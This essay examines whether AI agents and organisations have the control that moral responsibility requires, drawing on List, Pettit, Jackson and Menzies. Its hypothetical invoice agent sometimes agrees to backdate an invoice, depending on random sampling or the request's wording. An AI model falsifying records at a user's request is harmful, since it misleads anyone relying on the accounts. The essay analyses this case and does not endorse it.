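# Random sampling, prompt sensitivity and an AI agent's control over its choices

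## What is control over a choice, and why might an AI agent lack it?

Control over one's choices is one of the conditions philosophers most often set for moral responsibility. A sleeper who knocks a vase off the bedside table causes the damage but does not control it, and few people would blame him. Control is also in question for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send messages, edit records and pay bills as well as write text. These programs pick their words partly at random, and a small change in the text they receive can change what they do. Some authors conclude that they lack the control that blame requires. But List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that electronic hardware does not prevent a system from meeting the conditions of responsibility, though he grants that existing systems may not yet meet them.

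The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out those conditions with organisations in mind. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, they argued that a company, a court or a state can deserve blame in its own right, over and above its members. The account applies to machines more easily than most because the conditions don't mention brains or feelings. List draws the parallel himself, describing organised groups as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

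### Three conditions for responsibility

Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, gives the book's three conditions. The agent must face a normatively significant choice, meaning one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge the options in those terms. And it must have the control required to choose between them. His example is Volkswagen's breach of emissions laws. The choice mattered because extra emissions impose costs on other people. The company understood those costs, and it could have complied with the law, since nobody forced it to cheat.

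List and Pettit call an agent that meets all three conditions "fit to be held responsible" for its choice, meaning that it can properly be blamed if it chose badly and praised if it chose well. This requires much more than causing the result. List remarks that a hurricane can cause huge damage without being responsible for any of it.

Pettit explains the third condition as requiring that the choice be truly up to the agent. On his account, an agent has this control when it can act on its own assessment of the options. Someone who sees which option is right but cannot act on that judgment meets the other two conditions and fails the third. List adds that the obstacle may lie outside the agent or in its own psychology.

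List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives two minimum requirements for control, one of which is that the agent can choose between alternative possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry likewise presents the ability to have done otherwise as one standard, though partial, account of the power responsible agents exercise. List acknowledges that not everyone accepts this requirement.

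The other requirement is that the agent's intentional state (a belief, goal or intention) makes the difference to what it does. This means that the agent would not have done the act without that state, and would have done it in similar circumstances with it. List contrasts this with a "sub-agential fluke", such as an uncontrollable reflex or a spasm. A man whose arm jerks upward at an auction makes the same movement as a bidder, but not because of anything he believed or wanted.

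List (2025) has since applied much the same test to machines in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asking whether a system is an intentional agent, has alternatives open to it and causally controls what it does. He claims that a system that passes has free will only "in a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense".

### How an AI agent comes to act

Suppose an AI agent handles a firm's invoices, and in January a manager asks it to put a December date on a new one so that the sale counts towards last year's accounts. The agent may refuse, replying that it cannot enter a false date, or it may comply. The choice clearly meets the first condition, since a false date would mislead anyone who relies on the accounts.

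The core of the agent is a language model. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers adjust the weights during training, at first by having the model predict the next token in huge quantities of human writing. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The invoice agent runs on the same weights as every other customer's agent built on that model. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives at a given moment, distinguishes one use from another. Here it includes the firm's standing instructions, the manager's message and perhaps the invoice itself.

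The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute a score for each token that might come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete, so a refusal of a hundred tokens takes a hundred draws. Each draw also changes the probabilities for later ones, because the model computes them from all the text so far, including its own earlier words. For example, a refusal becomes more likely once an answer has opened with an apology.

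None of this alters the firm's books until other software acts on the model's text. In the workflow that *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses as its template, a coordinating program called the wrapper sends the model a description of its task in ordinary language. The model returns text and instructions for tools, which are separate services such as an accounting system, and the wrapper approves or rejects those instructions. A tool may still reject an approved instruction, for instance because its access settings forbid the change. The model might well produce an instruction to alter the date, but the December date would appear in the accounts only if the wrapper passed the instruction on and the accounting system accepted it.

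That paper calls the wrapper the "AI agent" and counts the model and the tools as independent agents too. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, use "language model agent" for a system built around a model and equipped with memory and tools. Their usage is better for questions about control, since a wrapper alone could not answer the manager. They also stress that the model is stateless, meaning it keeps no record between calls. If the agent seems to remember that the same manager made a similar request last week, that is because the surrounding software saved the exchange and put it back into the prompt.

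An agent's behavior nevertheless looks more consistent to users than a series of random draws. The invoice agent may seem courteous, exact and averse to fraud in one exchange after another. Researchers call this relatively stable character, with its apparent values and aims, the model's persona in that context. Experiments are needed to test whether the persona shapes what the model does.

### Sampling and temperature

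The conversion of scores into probabilities uses a function called softmax, usually with a setting called temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of token *i*, *s* is its score and *T* is the temperature. The sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while a high temperature narrows the gaps and makes the other tokens, taken together, more likely.

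Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the first token's probability is 7.39 divided by their sum, which is 0.73. At temperature 0.5 the scores become 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. At temperature 2 they become 1 and 0.5, and it falls to 0.62. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1. Engineers call the limiting case, in which the software always takes the top-scoring token, greedy decoding.

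Suppose the first token begins a refusal to backdate the invoice and the second begins a reply that complies. Real answers seldom depend entirely on one word, but this simplification shows how quickly small chances add up when a firm runs the agent many times.

| Temperature | Chance of refusal in one run | Chance of at least one compliance in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
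| 2 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes two other common ways to limit the draw. Top-k sampling admits only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling admits the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling would admit only the first token, and the agent would refuse every time. With a threshold of 0.9, it would admit both tokens, and the agent would comply in about one run in four.

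The firm that deploys the agent may not be able to choose among these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, from a company that resells access to many models, lists temperature, top-p (another name for nucleus sampling) and top-k as settings that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message saying that a small GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. These are second-hand reports about particular models, but a firm using such a model has to accept the randomness the supplier has built in.

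### The same request, two answers

Suppose the firm runs two copies of its invoice agent with the same weights and the same prompt, and both receive the manager's message. One copy refuses and the other changes the date. The instructions, message and persona are the same in both cases, which differ only in the outcome of the random draws.

The agent may meet List's first requirement, since both outcomes were possible, but it may fail the second. If its apparent aversion to fraud was present in both runs and one run still ended in fraud, the aversion does not seem to have made the difference. The random draw did, and a random draw inside the system looks like the spasm at the auction. Perrier and Bennett similarly observe that theories of agency usually assume consistent behaviour under identical conditions, which random sampling makes hard to guarantee. Keshet goes further and denies that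 sampling could ever amount to choosing.

However, randomness puts an agent's control in doubt only when it changes the choice, as when one run leaves the record alone and another falsifies it. Two runs may also do the same thing in different words, as when one copy writes "I can't backdate this" and the other "I'm afraid the date has to stay as it is". This doesn't put control in doubt, just as a person doesn't lack control over a refusal because she might have phrased it differently. How much of the randomness in actual agents changes their choices is an empirical question, and we can't answer it with the arithmetic of the two-token example.

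### A new wording, a new answer

Sensitivity to wording raises a different worry, which would remain even without random sampling. Suppose the manager writes "Please put 29 December on this invoice" and the agent refuses. She then asks "Could you date this one 29 December?" and the agent does it. Her purpose, the facts and the harm to anyone who relies on the accounts are the same both times. If the answer changed because the phrasing did, it is hard to see how the agent's judgment of backdating could have determined it.

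Perrier and Bennett report that slight changes in phrasing can greatly change a model's response. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports experiments in which morally irrelevant material shifted which actions models chose.

Some changes to a prompt give the agent a reason to answer differently. Suppose the manager had added that the firm delivered the goods on 29 December, that it should have issued the invoice the same day and that the January date was a clerk's typing error. A different answer would then be evidence of control, because an agent that refused whatever anyone told it would be as unresponsive as one that complied with everything. The difficulty concerns irrelevant changes, which leave the reasons for and against as they were. In practice, relevant and irrelevant changes can be hard to tell apart, because a casual phrasing may faintly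 suggest that the correction is routine.

Addressing one of the two worries can also make the other worse. A prompt affects the outcome by changing the scores. Suppose that one phrasing of a request gives refusal a score of 1.1 and compliance a score of 1.0, and that another phrasing reverses them. At temperature 1, switching from the first phrasing to the second lowers the chance of refusal only from 0.52 to 0.48. Under greedy decoding, the first phrasing always produces a refusal and the second always produces compliance. A firm that removes the randomness to get the same answer to the same request may therefore make its agent more sensitive to phrasing. A defence of the agent's control has to answer both worries, and answering one may not help with the other.

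### Whether the persona does anything

Both worries assume that the agent has a character or values that ought to determine its choices but may not. A more basic doubt is whether a character or values could determine anything. Every token the invoice agent writes results from arithmetic on the weights and the prompt, followed by a random draw. Someone with enough patience could do the whole computation with pencil, paper and dice, without ever needing to mention a scrupulous bookkeeper. If the weights, the prompt and the draw fully account for the refusal, they seem to leave no causal role for the persona, and talk of its aversion to fraud may be only a convenient description of the output.

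This doubt would remain even if the agent refused every time, however the request was phrased. Consistent refusals would show that something reliably produces them, but not whether it is the persona or only the mechanisms underlying it.

Organised groups present a similar puzzle, because whatever a company does, some employee does. List and Pettit reply by appealing to program explanation, on which a higher-level feature can matter to a result by ensuring, or making probable, that some lower-level cause brings it about. Even if this reply works for groups, it may not work for a persona, because a company consists of people who have intentions of their own, while a model's weights are numbers.

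### Control is one condition among three

Even if all these doubts have good answers and the invoice agent does control whether it backdates, it may not be responsible. It might not understand that a false date wrongs anyone, or it might be unable to tell that the date is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* entry treats what the agent knows or could have known as a separate topic, and List's restatement of the conditions for AI systems likewise separates knowledge from control. He also requires moral agency, the capacity to make normative judgments and respond to them, and he thinks there is still a big gap between this and the goal-directed behaviour already common in AI systems. Keshet would add other requirements, including mental states whose meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter.

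Deciding whether the agent is to blame does not settle whether the people around it are. The manager who asked for the false date can be blamed either way. According to List, operators, owners, regulators and designers may bear responsibility for what an AI system does, to the extent that they actually played a part.

Showing that an AI agent lacks control may not show that it isn't responsible, because some philosophers doubt that responsibility requires control. Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME, whose founding rules bar it from giving any weight to reasons that favour the environment. It fells a forest and poisons the groundwater, and given its rules it could not have decided otherwise. Under List and Pettit's third condition it has an excuse, yet he thinks many people would still blame it even after they understood how it works. He argues that blame is a response to the objectionable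 judgment an action expresses, and that a lack of control usually excuses because it usually prevents an action from expressing such a judgment. He concedes that committed defenders of the control requirement will not share his reaction.

Even if Piovarchy is right, the example gives limited support for blaming the invoice agent. ACME does wrong consistently because of how its founders set it up, so it is easy to read a judgment into what it does. This is much harder with an agent that refuses in nine runs and complies in the tenth, because it is not obvious which answer expresses its judgment.

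## How can a group control what its members do?

When a company backdates an invoice, an employee has to type the false date. If the employee could have refused, it is hard to see how the choice could be up to the company, as the control condition requires.

Pettit's answer uses an idea that he and the philosopher Frank Jackson developed for a more general problem. People often explain events by citing temperatures, shapes and beliefs, although much smaller things, such as molecules and nerve cells, seem to do all the causing. In *Program Explanation*, Jackson and Pettit (1990) asked how such explanations could still be causal.

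### Efficacy and relevance

Jackson and Pettit distinguish two ways in which a property can matter to an effect. A causally efficacious property is one in virtue of which the effect comes about, so that its presence does some of the producing. A causally relevant property is one that a causal explanation may properly cite. It is tempting to treat these as the same thing, and the problem arises when we do. It depends on four assumptions:

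1. A causal explanation must cite a property that is causally relevant to the effect.
2. A property is causally relevant only if it is causally efficacious.
3. A higher-level property is not efficacious if it meets the three conditions set out below.
4. Many good causal explanations cite properties that meet those conditions.

Any three of these assumptions could be true together, but not all four. The conditions compare a higher-level property, F, with a distinct lower-level property, G. F is not efficacious in producing an effect if all of the following hold:

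- F could be efficacious only if G were.
- F does not help to bring G about, as an earlier link in a causal chain would.
- F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as a partner would.

F can depend on G and still be a cause. Striking a match starts a fire only if the flame does, but the strike is a cause because it produces the flame. The oxygen in the room also contributes to the fire only if the flame does, and it is a cause because it acts together with the flame. But if F depends on G and neither helps produce G nor acts together with it, F contributes nothing to the effect.

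This rests on what philosophers call the exclusion principle. Szigeti's *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control* states it for properties that supervene on others, meaning that the higher-level property cannot change unless something changes at the lower level. If a lower-level property is enough to cause an effect, then typically no property that supervenes on it also causes that effect. The exception is overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough to produce the effect, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.

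### The flask of boiling water

Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. Most people would say it cracked because the water boiled. On a finer scale, the crack began when a particular molecule, or a small cluster of molecules, hit the glass with enough momentum to break it. This simplifies the physics, since the pressure of a great many molecules contributes to a real crack, but the reasoning would be the same for a larger cluster.

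The boiling depends on the molecule, because it could crack the glass only if some molecule or cluster struck hard enough. The burner under the flask set that molecule moving, but the boiling didn't, because the water's temperature consists in how its molecules, including this one, are moving. The boiling also didn't add a push of its own or weaken the glass, as a scratch might have. It therefore meets all three conditions and is not efficacious. If only efficacious properties were relevant, "the water boiled" would not explain the crack, and the same reasoning would undermine explanations in biology, psychology and economics.

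Jackson and Pettit avoid this result by arguing that a property can be relevant without being efficacious. Boiling water contains so many fast molecules that one is almost bound to hit the glass hard enough to crack it. If the molecule that cracked the glass had gone elsewhere, another would have cracked it instead. The boiling is relevant to the crack because it ensures that some efficacious molecule will be there. Szigeti quotes Jackson and Pettit as writing of "ensuring" that lower-level factors will produce the effect, or of "making it probable".

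They call this relation programming, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although only the machine's physical parts produce them. A program explanation cites a programming property and gives information that an account of the efficacious cause would omit. A physicist who recorded only the path of the molecule that broke the glass would know what produced the crack, but not that the flask would have cracked even without that molecule.

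However, not every higher-level property of the water is relevant to the crack. The water may have come from a well and been in the flask since Tuesday, but neither fact makes it certain or even probable that a molecule will hit the glass with enough force to crack it.

### The square peg and the uranium sample

The relation doesn't depend on having many moving parts. Suppose a carpenter tries to push a peg 2 cm square through a round hole 2 cm across. With the peg centred, each corner overhangs the edge of the hole by about 4 mm. The peg stops because the wood at its corners meets the board around the hole and neither gives way. That resistance is efficacious, but the squareness is not, because it exerts no force beyond that of the wood.

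If the peg and board are rigid, the peg's squareness ensures that some part of it will overlap some part of the board. If the carpenter turns the peg, its corners will meet different parts of the board, but it still won't go through. Squareness therefore explains why the peg fails at every angle she might try, whereas an account of the particular fibres that collided would explain only one attempt.

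In another of Jackson and Pettit's examples, a sample of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. The radiation comes from the particular atoms that decay, and the fact that some atoms or other are decaying is not an additional source. But this fact guarantees that particular atoms are producing the radiation, so an explanation can properly cite it without identifying them.

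Uranium also illustrates the weaker relation of making an effect probable. Half of any quantity of uranium-238, the most common form, decays in about 4.5 billion years, and nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. But one gram contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, of which about 12,400 decay every second. The chance that none decays in a given thousandth of a second is about four in a million. A gram of uranium therefore makes radiation almost certain, although chance determines which atoms produce it.

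The same account applies to psychology. A woman's intention to open a window explains why her arm moves, although her nerves and muscles produce the movement. The intention is relevant because it ensures, or makes probable, that some suitable pattern of nerve activity occurs, and a slightly different pattern would have worked too. So philosophers are simplifying when they call a clerk's action the efficacious cause of what a company does. Szigeti notes that, on this view, only the physical events that make up the action are strictly efficacious.

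### From molecules to members

Pettit applied program explanation to organisations in his 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated*, where he accepts that members do whatever a group does, and do it intentionally. List and Pettit, in *Group Agency*, defend the same position. The argument they have to answer runs as follows:

1. Whatever a group does, individual members do.
2. Members who act for a group control what they do.
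3. A group and its members cannot both control the same action.
4. Therefore a group does not control what it does.

The first premise is widely accepted, because a company can act only through its staff. Rejecting the second premise by saying that members lose control when they act for a group would excuse a clerk for knowingly entering a false date just because she did it at work. List and Pettit instead reject the claim that a group and its members cannot both have control.

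They support this with the flask. The boiling ensures that the flask will crack somehow, and the molecule determines where and when. Similarly, a company can ensure that some member enters a false date, while the clerk who enters it determines that she, and not a colleague, does so. Both have control over the entry, and the control one has doesn't reduce the other's.

A company controls what its members do through procedures for deciding what to do and assigning the tasks to particular people, and it has others who can take over. Szigeti calls the group's purposes, policies and judgments the "program" that its members carry out. His examples include groups committed to helping the poor, conquering the Japanese market or winning at the Olympics, and he notes that a group may write its purpose into a constitution or only tacitly agree on it.

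But unlike a molecule, a clerk can understand what the company wants and refuse to do it. Pettit wants to preserve this difference. Many of the usual examples of group responsibility involve employees who seem fully responsible for what they do in the company's name. Szigeti says that the group must therefore have enough control to be responsible without taking away its members' control. If a company controlled its staff by overriding their wills, holding it responsible would excuse the people who carried out its decisions.

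### When a member drops out

Suppose the invoicing firm employs only people. In January its directors decide to move twelve sales into last year's accounts to meet a target set by the bank. The finance manager gives the twelve invoices to a clerk, Ana, and tells her to date them 29 December. Ana enters three and then falls ill. The manager passes the other nine to Ben, who finishes them the next day.

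The two clerks made the false entries, but neither was indispensable. Ana's illness is like the first molecule missing the glass. The firm's arrangements ensured that when one member dropped out another would do the work, so the January sale would end up in December's figures whoever entered it. Whether the firm controlled the result depends on what would have happened in other circumstances.

| Suppose that | What would have followed | Why it matters |
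|---|---|---|
| Ana had stayed well | She would have entered all twelve false dates | The result did not depend on Ben |
| Ben had refused | The manager would have found someone else or entered the dates herself | The result did not depend on any one willing clerk |
| The directors had decided against backdating | Neither clerk would have entered a false date | The result depended on the firm's decision |
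| Ana had refused at the start | She would have entered no false dates | Ana kept control over her own part |

The most visible sign of group control is that one member can replace another, but this isn't enough for control. If the clerks had long backdated January invoices and would have done so whatever the directors decided, Ben would still have taken over from Ana and the false dates would still have gone in. But the directors' decision would have made no difference, so the firm would not have controlled the outcome by making it. The firm has control only if its decision also makes a difference to the outcome, a requirement that some philosophers develop into a separate account of causation as difference-making.

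Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, requires that an agent could have acted on its judgment because the judgment required it. For the firm, this means that if the directors had concluded that backdating was wrong, the clerks would have left the dates alone because of that conclusion. It wouldn't be enough if the bank's computer had happened to reject all December dates that week, because the accounts would then have been honest by coincidence and not because of a decision by the firm.

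The replacement also has to happen for the right reason. Suppose that Ben knew nothing of the instructions and backdated the nine invoices because of a private grudge against the auditors. Someone would still have stepped in for Ana, but only by luck. As Szigeti describes the argument, its defenders claim that another member would have acted and that the group's programming is the reason. In the original example, Ben takes over because the manager reassigns the work to carry out the directors' decision.

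An organised group also responds to evidence. Pettit says that a company's decision-making structure governs how it would revise its judgments in response to new information and how it would then act. If the directors had learned that the bank would compare the invoices with the delivery notes, they might have dropped the plan, and the manager would then have withdrawn her instructions. A crowd cannot revise a plan in this way because it has no procedure for making decisions that its members would then carry out.

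### How firmly a group can ensure a result

Since clerks can refuse, a company can seldom guarantee a result, but it can make one more probable by asking several clerks. Suppose a manager can ask three clerks in turn, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. All three would refuse in 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so one of them would enter the false dates in the other 97.3 per cent. If the manager could ask only one clerk, the figure would be 70 per cent.

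The clerks are equally free to refuse in both cases, but the firm with more people to ask has more control over the outcome. This suggests that group control comes in degrees, and that a small firm whose only bookkeeper is known for her scruples may have little control over whether its accounts contain false dates. It would still have control over recording the true dates, because its bookkeeper would readily carry out a decision to do so.

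Real refusals would not be independent. If Ana resigned in protest, Ben might be more likely to refuse, and the figure of 97.3 per cent would be too high. If the firm punished refusal, he might be less likely to refuse. Threats would also raise a question about Ben's own responsibility, because Pettit excuses people who give in to pressure that it would have taken heroism to resist.

Every clerk in the finance department might also leave over a period of ten years, and the firm might still date its invoices the same way because each new clerk learned the policy on arrival. Szigeti reports that defenders of group control treat this continuity as further evidence for their view. It is good evidence that the policy explains the practice, rather than the character of any particular clerk. But a policy can survive a change of staff through inertia, so continuity alone doesn't show whether the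 firm could still change it.

### Whose decision do the members carry out?

Even if the firm's arrangements ensure that some clerk enters the false dates, the control may belong to the directors. Pettit accepts that this can happen. If one person decides everything and the members only follow, the organisation expresses that person's mind and has none of its own. The firm itself has control only if its members carry out the firm's own judgment.

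Majority voting does not always produce such a judgment, because, as Pettit shows, it can lead to contradictions. His example uses abstract propositions, but the one here uses questions about a sale. Suppose that under the firm's rules a sale belongs to last year if, and only if, the goods had been delivered and the price agreed by 31 December. The three directors are trying to apply the rule honestly.

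| | Were the goods delivered in time? | Was the price agreed in time? | Does the sale belong to last year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Most of the directors think that the goods arrived in time, and most think that the price was settled in time, yet most deny that the sale belongs to last year, which follows from the two together. A firm that adopted the majority's answer to every question would tell its auditors that the sale met both requirements but did not belong to last year, and people would soon stop relying on what it told them.

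Pettit concludes that a group cannot leave its judgments to a mechanical rule, and that its members need a way to notice and correct inconsistencies. The simplest method he discusses is the straw vote. After each vote, members check whether the result fits what they have already accepted and, if it doesn't, look for a compromise. The three directors might keep the majority's answers about delivery and price and agree, as a firm, that the sale belongs to last year.

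The clerk who records the sale would then be carrying out a judgment that two of the three directors had individually rejected. Director B agrees with it, but she didn't impose it on the others. According to Moen, a critic of the view, the reasoning is that a group may have to form judgments that few or none of its members hold, so those judgments must belong to the group itself. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right, and it bears on control because the group's policy explains something that the directors' separate opinions do not.

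In the backdating case, all the directors may have wanted the false dates, and their shared wish would then explain the clerks' instructions just as well as a decision by the firm would. The best reply is that the firm's procedures would still have produced a consistent decision if the directors had disagreed. But this reply is most convincing if the firm actually follows such procedures. If the directors agree over lunch and then tell the manager, it is much easier to blame only the directors.

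### Companies that fail to control their staff

A company might accept the general argument but still claim that it had no control in a particular case. Pettit considers companies that sell toxic food or hide fatal design flaws in their cars. Such a company might say it knew this was wrong but lacked the means to monitor and police its employees. Pettit replies that even a company without those means usually has the institutional resources to set up a system of discipline. Its control therefore covers arrangements it could have made as well as those it did make.

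This reply is needed for disasters that nobody planned. The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. It had left port with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have shut them was asleep and nobody else shut them. An inquiry found that the operating company's safety standards were very poor, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List takes the case from Pettit and uses it to show how a disaster can happen without anyone being held adequately responsible.

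When the crewman failed to close the doors, nobody else closed them. The company had not ensured that someone would, so it did not program for a safe departure. But it may have programmed for an accident. Poor checks make it probable that somebody's lapse will eventually go uncorrected, and if this crewman had been awake, another lapse might have sunk a ship on another day. The company's sloppiness is therefore a good program explanation of the sinking.

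The invoicing firm decided to backdate its sales, but the ferry company did not decide to sink a ferry. The sinking was up to the company only if it could have introduced proper checks, and the sloppiness that made an accident probable does not show that it could have. An organisation can therefore program for a result without choosing it. Szigeti goes further and denies that programming for a result can make a group responsible for it, even when the group intends it.

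## Does programming for a result amount to control?

Szigeti objects that programming, as Jackson and Pettit define it, produces nothing. On his reading, saying that the water was boiling tells us only that another molecule would have cracked the flask if this one had missed. He leaves open whether such information improves an explanation, but argues that facts about what would have happened otherwise cannot make a group responsible for what did happen.

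He supports this with a comparison to statistical profiling. Suppose people with a certain psychological and social background are very likely to become burglars. If one of them doesn't rob a given street, another probably will, so the profile programs for burglaries much as the boiling programs for the crack. Szigeti calls it a category mistake to blame the profile. He treats this as separate from the moral question of whether a state may ever punish people because of their profile, since a state that did so would still be punishing people and not a statistic. He thinks a group's program is also only an abstract measure, in its case of a pattern in what members do, and he notes that Jackson and Pettit themselves once called the boiling an "aggregate statistic".

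### The reply that the group wrote its program

Nobody adopted the burglars' profile, whereas a group adopts its policies, often by a vote, and then tells its members to carry them out. A defender might say that the group's control consists in giving those instructions.

Szigeti answers that this only moves the problem back a step. Pettit accepts that whenever a group gives an instruction, some member gives it. If we couldn't see how the company controlled Ana when she typed the false date, it is no easier to see how it controlled the manager who told her to, or the directors who voted for the plan. Defenders also can't say that the instruction belongs to the group because the group is an agent. According to Szigeti, their own account requires a group to control what its members do before it counts as an agent.

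Szigeti also denies that it matters who wrote the program. A defender has to explain what the group contributes when a particular member carries it out. Ana typed the false dates voluntarily, and Ben made his own choice when he took over. Szigeti thinks the program made neither of them act and only allowed an observer to predict that somebody would. He therefore distrusts the claim that a program "ensures" a result, because the word sounds causal and defenders insist that programming is not causal.

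A defender could reply that the company programs for the manager's instructions just as it programs for the clerks' entries. But this helps only if programming is a kind of control, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with a profile is less convincing. Researchers could rewrite the burglars' profile without preventing any burglaries, but neither clerk would have entered a false date if the directors had dropped their plan. The directors' decision seems to matter in a way the profile doesn't, and the definition of programming doesn't capture this difference.

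### Explaining a result and causing it

Some critics doubt that we can learn much about causes from the usefulness of higher-level explanations. In another of Jackson and Pettit's examples, Bob's cough annoys a conductor. Since anyone's cough would have done the same, "someone coughed" seems the better explanation. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* explains this differently, by separating an explanation's basis, which describes what happened, from its link, which connects what happened to the result. More information improves both. Naming Bob makes the basis more informative, and extending the link to "if anyone coughs, the conductor gets annoyed" makes the link more informative.

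The same treatment works for the invoices. Ana typed the false dates, and if the directors decide to backdate, some clerk will type false dates. Someone could accept both statements, find them informative and still doubt that a company has any causal power of its own.

The exclusion principle strengthens that doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes exclusion as the leading objection to the view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one. A higher-level state's realiser is the lower-level state that makes it up on a given occasion. Jackson and Pettit defend the role of a woman's intention in raising her arm on the grounds that the arm would have gone up whichever nerve pattern had been the intention's realiser.

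Critics answer that this kind of invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for causal relevance. It isn't sufficient, as an example discussed in List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009) shows. A man who takes contraceptive pills will not become pregnant, whichever brand he takes, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Invariance isn't necessary either, because a cause may work in only one of its forms. If Ana is deaf and the manager gives her a written instruction to type the date, the instruction explains why she types it, although a spoken one would have had no effect. If the critics are right, the actual nerve pattern may still exclude the woman's intention as a cause, even though other patterns would also have raised her arm.

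The computer game Pong is another apparent counterexample. On the screen, a bat seems to knock a ball back, but the computer draws both, and the image of the bat doesn't push the image of the ball. According to *Playing Pong with the Mind?*, the program model implies that there is causation in the game even where one event intuitively does nothing to bring about the other.

### Causes as difference-makers

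List and Menzies respond to the exclusion problem by changing the account of causation. On their view, a cause is whatever makes the difference to the effect. A property F makes the difference to an effect G if it meets two conditions:

- The presence condition: in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, G is present.
- The absence condition: in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

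They also write the conditions as a pair of counterfactuals, using an arrow that means "if this were so, that would be so":

$$F \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg F \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg G$$

The man's contraceptive pills meet the presence condition and fail the absence condition, since he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

Together, the conditions select a cause at the right level of detail. Suppose patients can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg of a drug, and it cures them only at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because a patient who took 100 mg would have stayed ill. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because 200 mg would also have worked. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it made the difference.

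List and Menzies apply this to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy against 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate. So if the particular sequence behind one reach hadn't occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the sequence fails the absence condition.

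The presence condition would be trivial without the phrase "every relevantly similar situation". On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if F were present, G would be present" is automatically true whenever both are actually present. Even "a dose above 50 mg" would then meet the condition for the patient who recovered. List and Menzies avoid this by treating some slightly different situations as just as close to reality as the actual one, so the effect must follow in those too.

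### A committee vote

Suppose a club's committee has five members, and its secretary carries out whatever the majority decides. Amir, Beth and Carl vote to sell the clubhouse, Dina and Evan vote against, and the secretary puts it up for sale. Of the 32 possible combinations of votes, 16 would have led to a sale. We count as relevantly similar the actual combination and the five in which one member switches sides, and we consider others only where none of these six fits the condition.

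| Possible cause | Presence condition | Absence condition |
|---|---|---|
| A majority voted for the sale | Met | Met |
| Amir, Beth and Carl voted for it, and Dina and Evan against | Met | Fails: if Dina had switched, it would have passed 4–1 |
| At least two members voted for it | Fails: if Carl had switched, it would have lost 2–3 | Met |
| Amir voted for it | Fails: if Beth had switched, it would have lost 2–3 | Met |

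Only the majority makes a difference to the result. The exact pattern of votes is too specific to be the cause, because the same result would have followed without it. The same would be true of a particular molecule's impact on the flask. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, meaning that the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It reverses the usual argument, in which the physical details exclude the higher-level state as a cause.

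The higher-level state isn't always the cause. If the secretary secretly obeyed Amir alone, the sale would have gone ahead even if Beth had switched and the motion had failed. The majority would then fail the absence condition, and Amir's vote would make the difference. List and Menzies therefore think that philosophers cannot settle in advance which level contains the cause and have to examine each system.

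The verdict also depends on which situations count as similar. If we hold the other four votes fixed, Amir's vote meets both conditions, because switching it would have stopped the sale. List and Menzies accept that context affects which situations count as similar. They suggest that in the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, researchers typically expect a higher-level cause to keep its effect when its physical realiser changes. This is a reasonable expectation for a committee whose decisions should stand whoever is in the majority, but it is an assumption about the kind of cause we are looking for.

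Jaegwon Kim, the best-known defender of the exclusion principle, would reject the whole approach, because he thinks causes produce their effects and such dependence is too weak to count as causation. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly, whereas randomised experiments test for difference-making, and people need to know what makes a difference in order to control things. This is a good reply if the question is about control, but it's less satisfying if we want to know what moved the secretary's hand.

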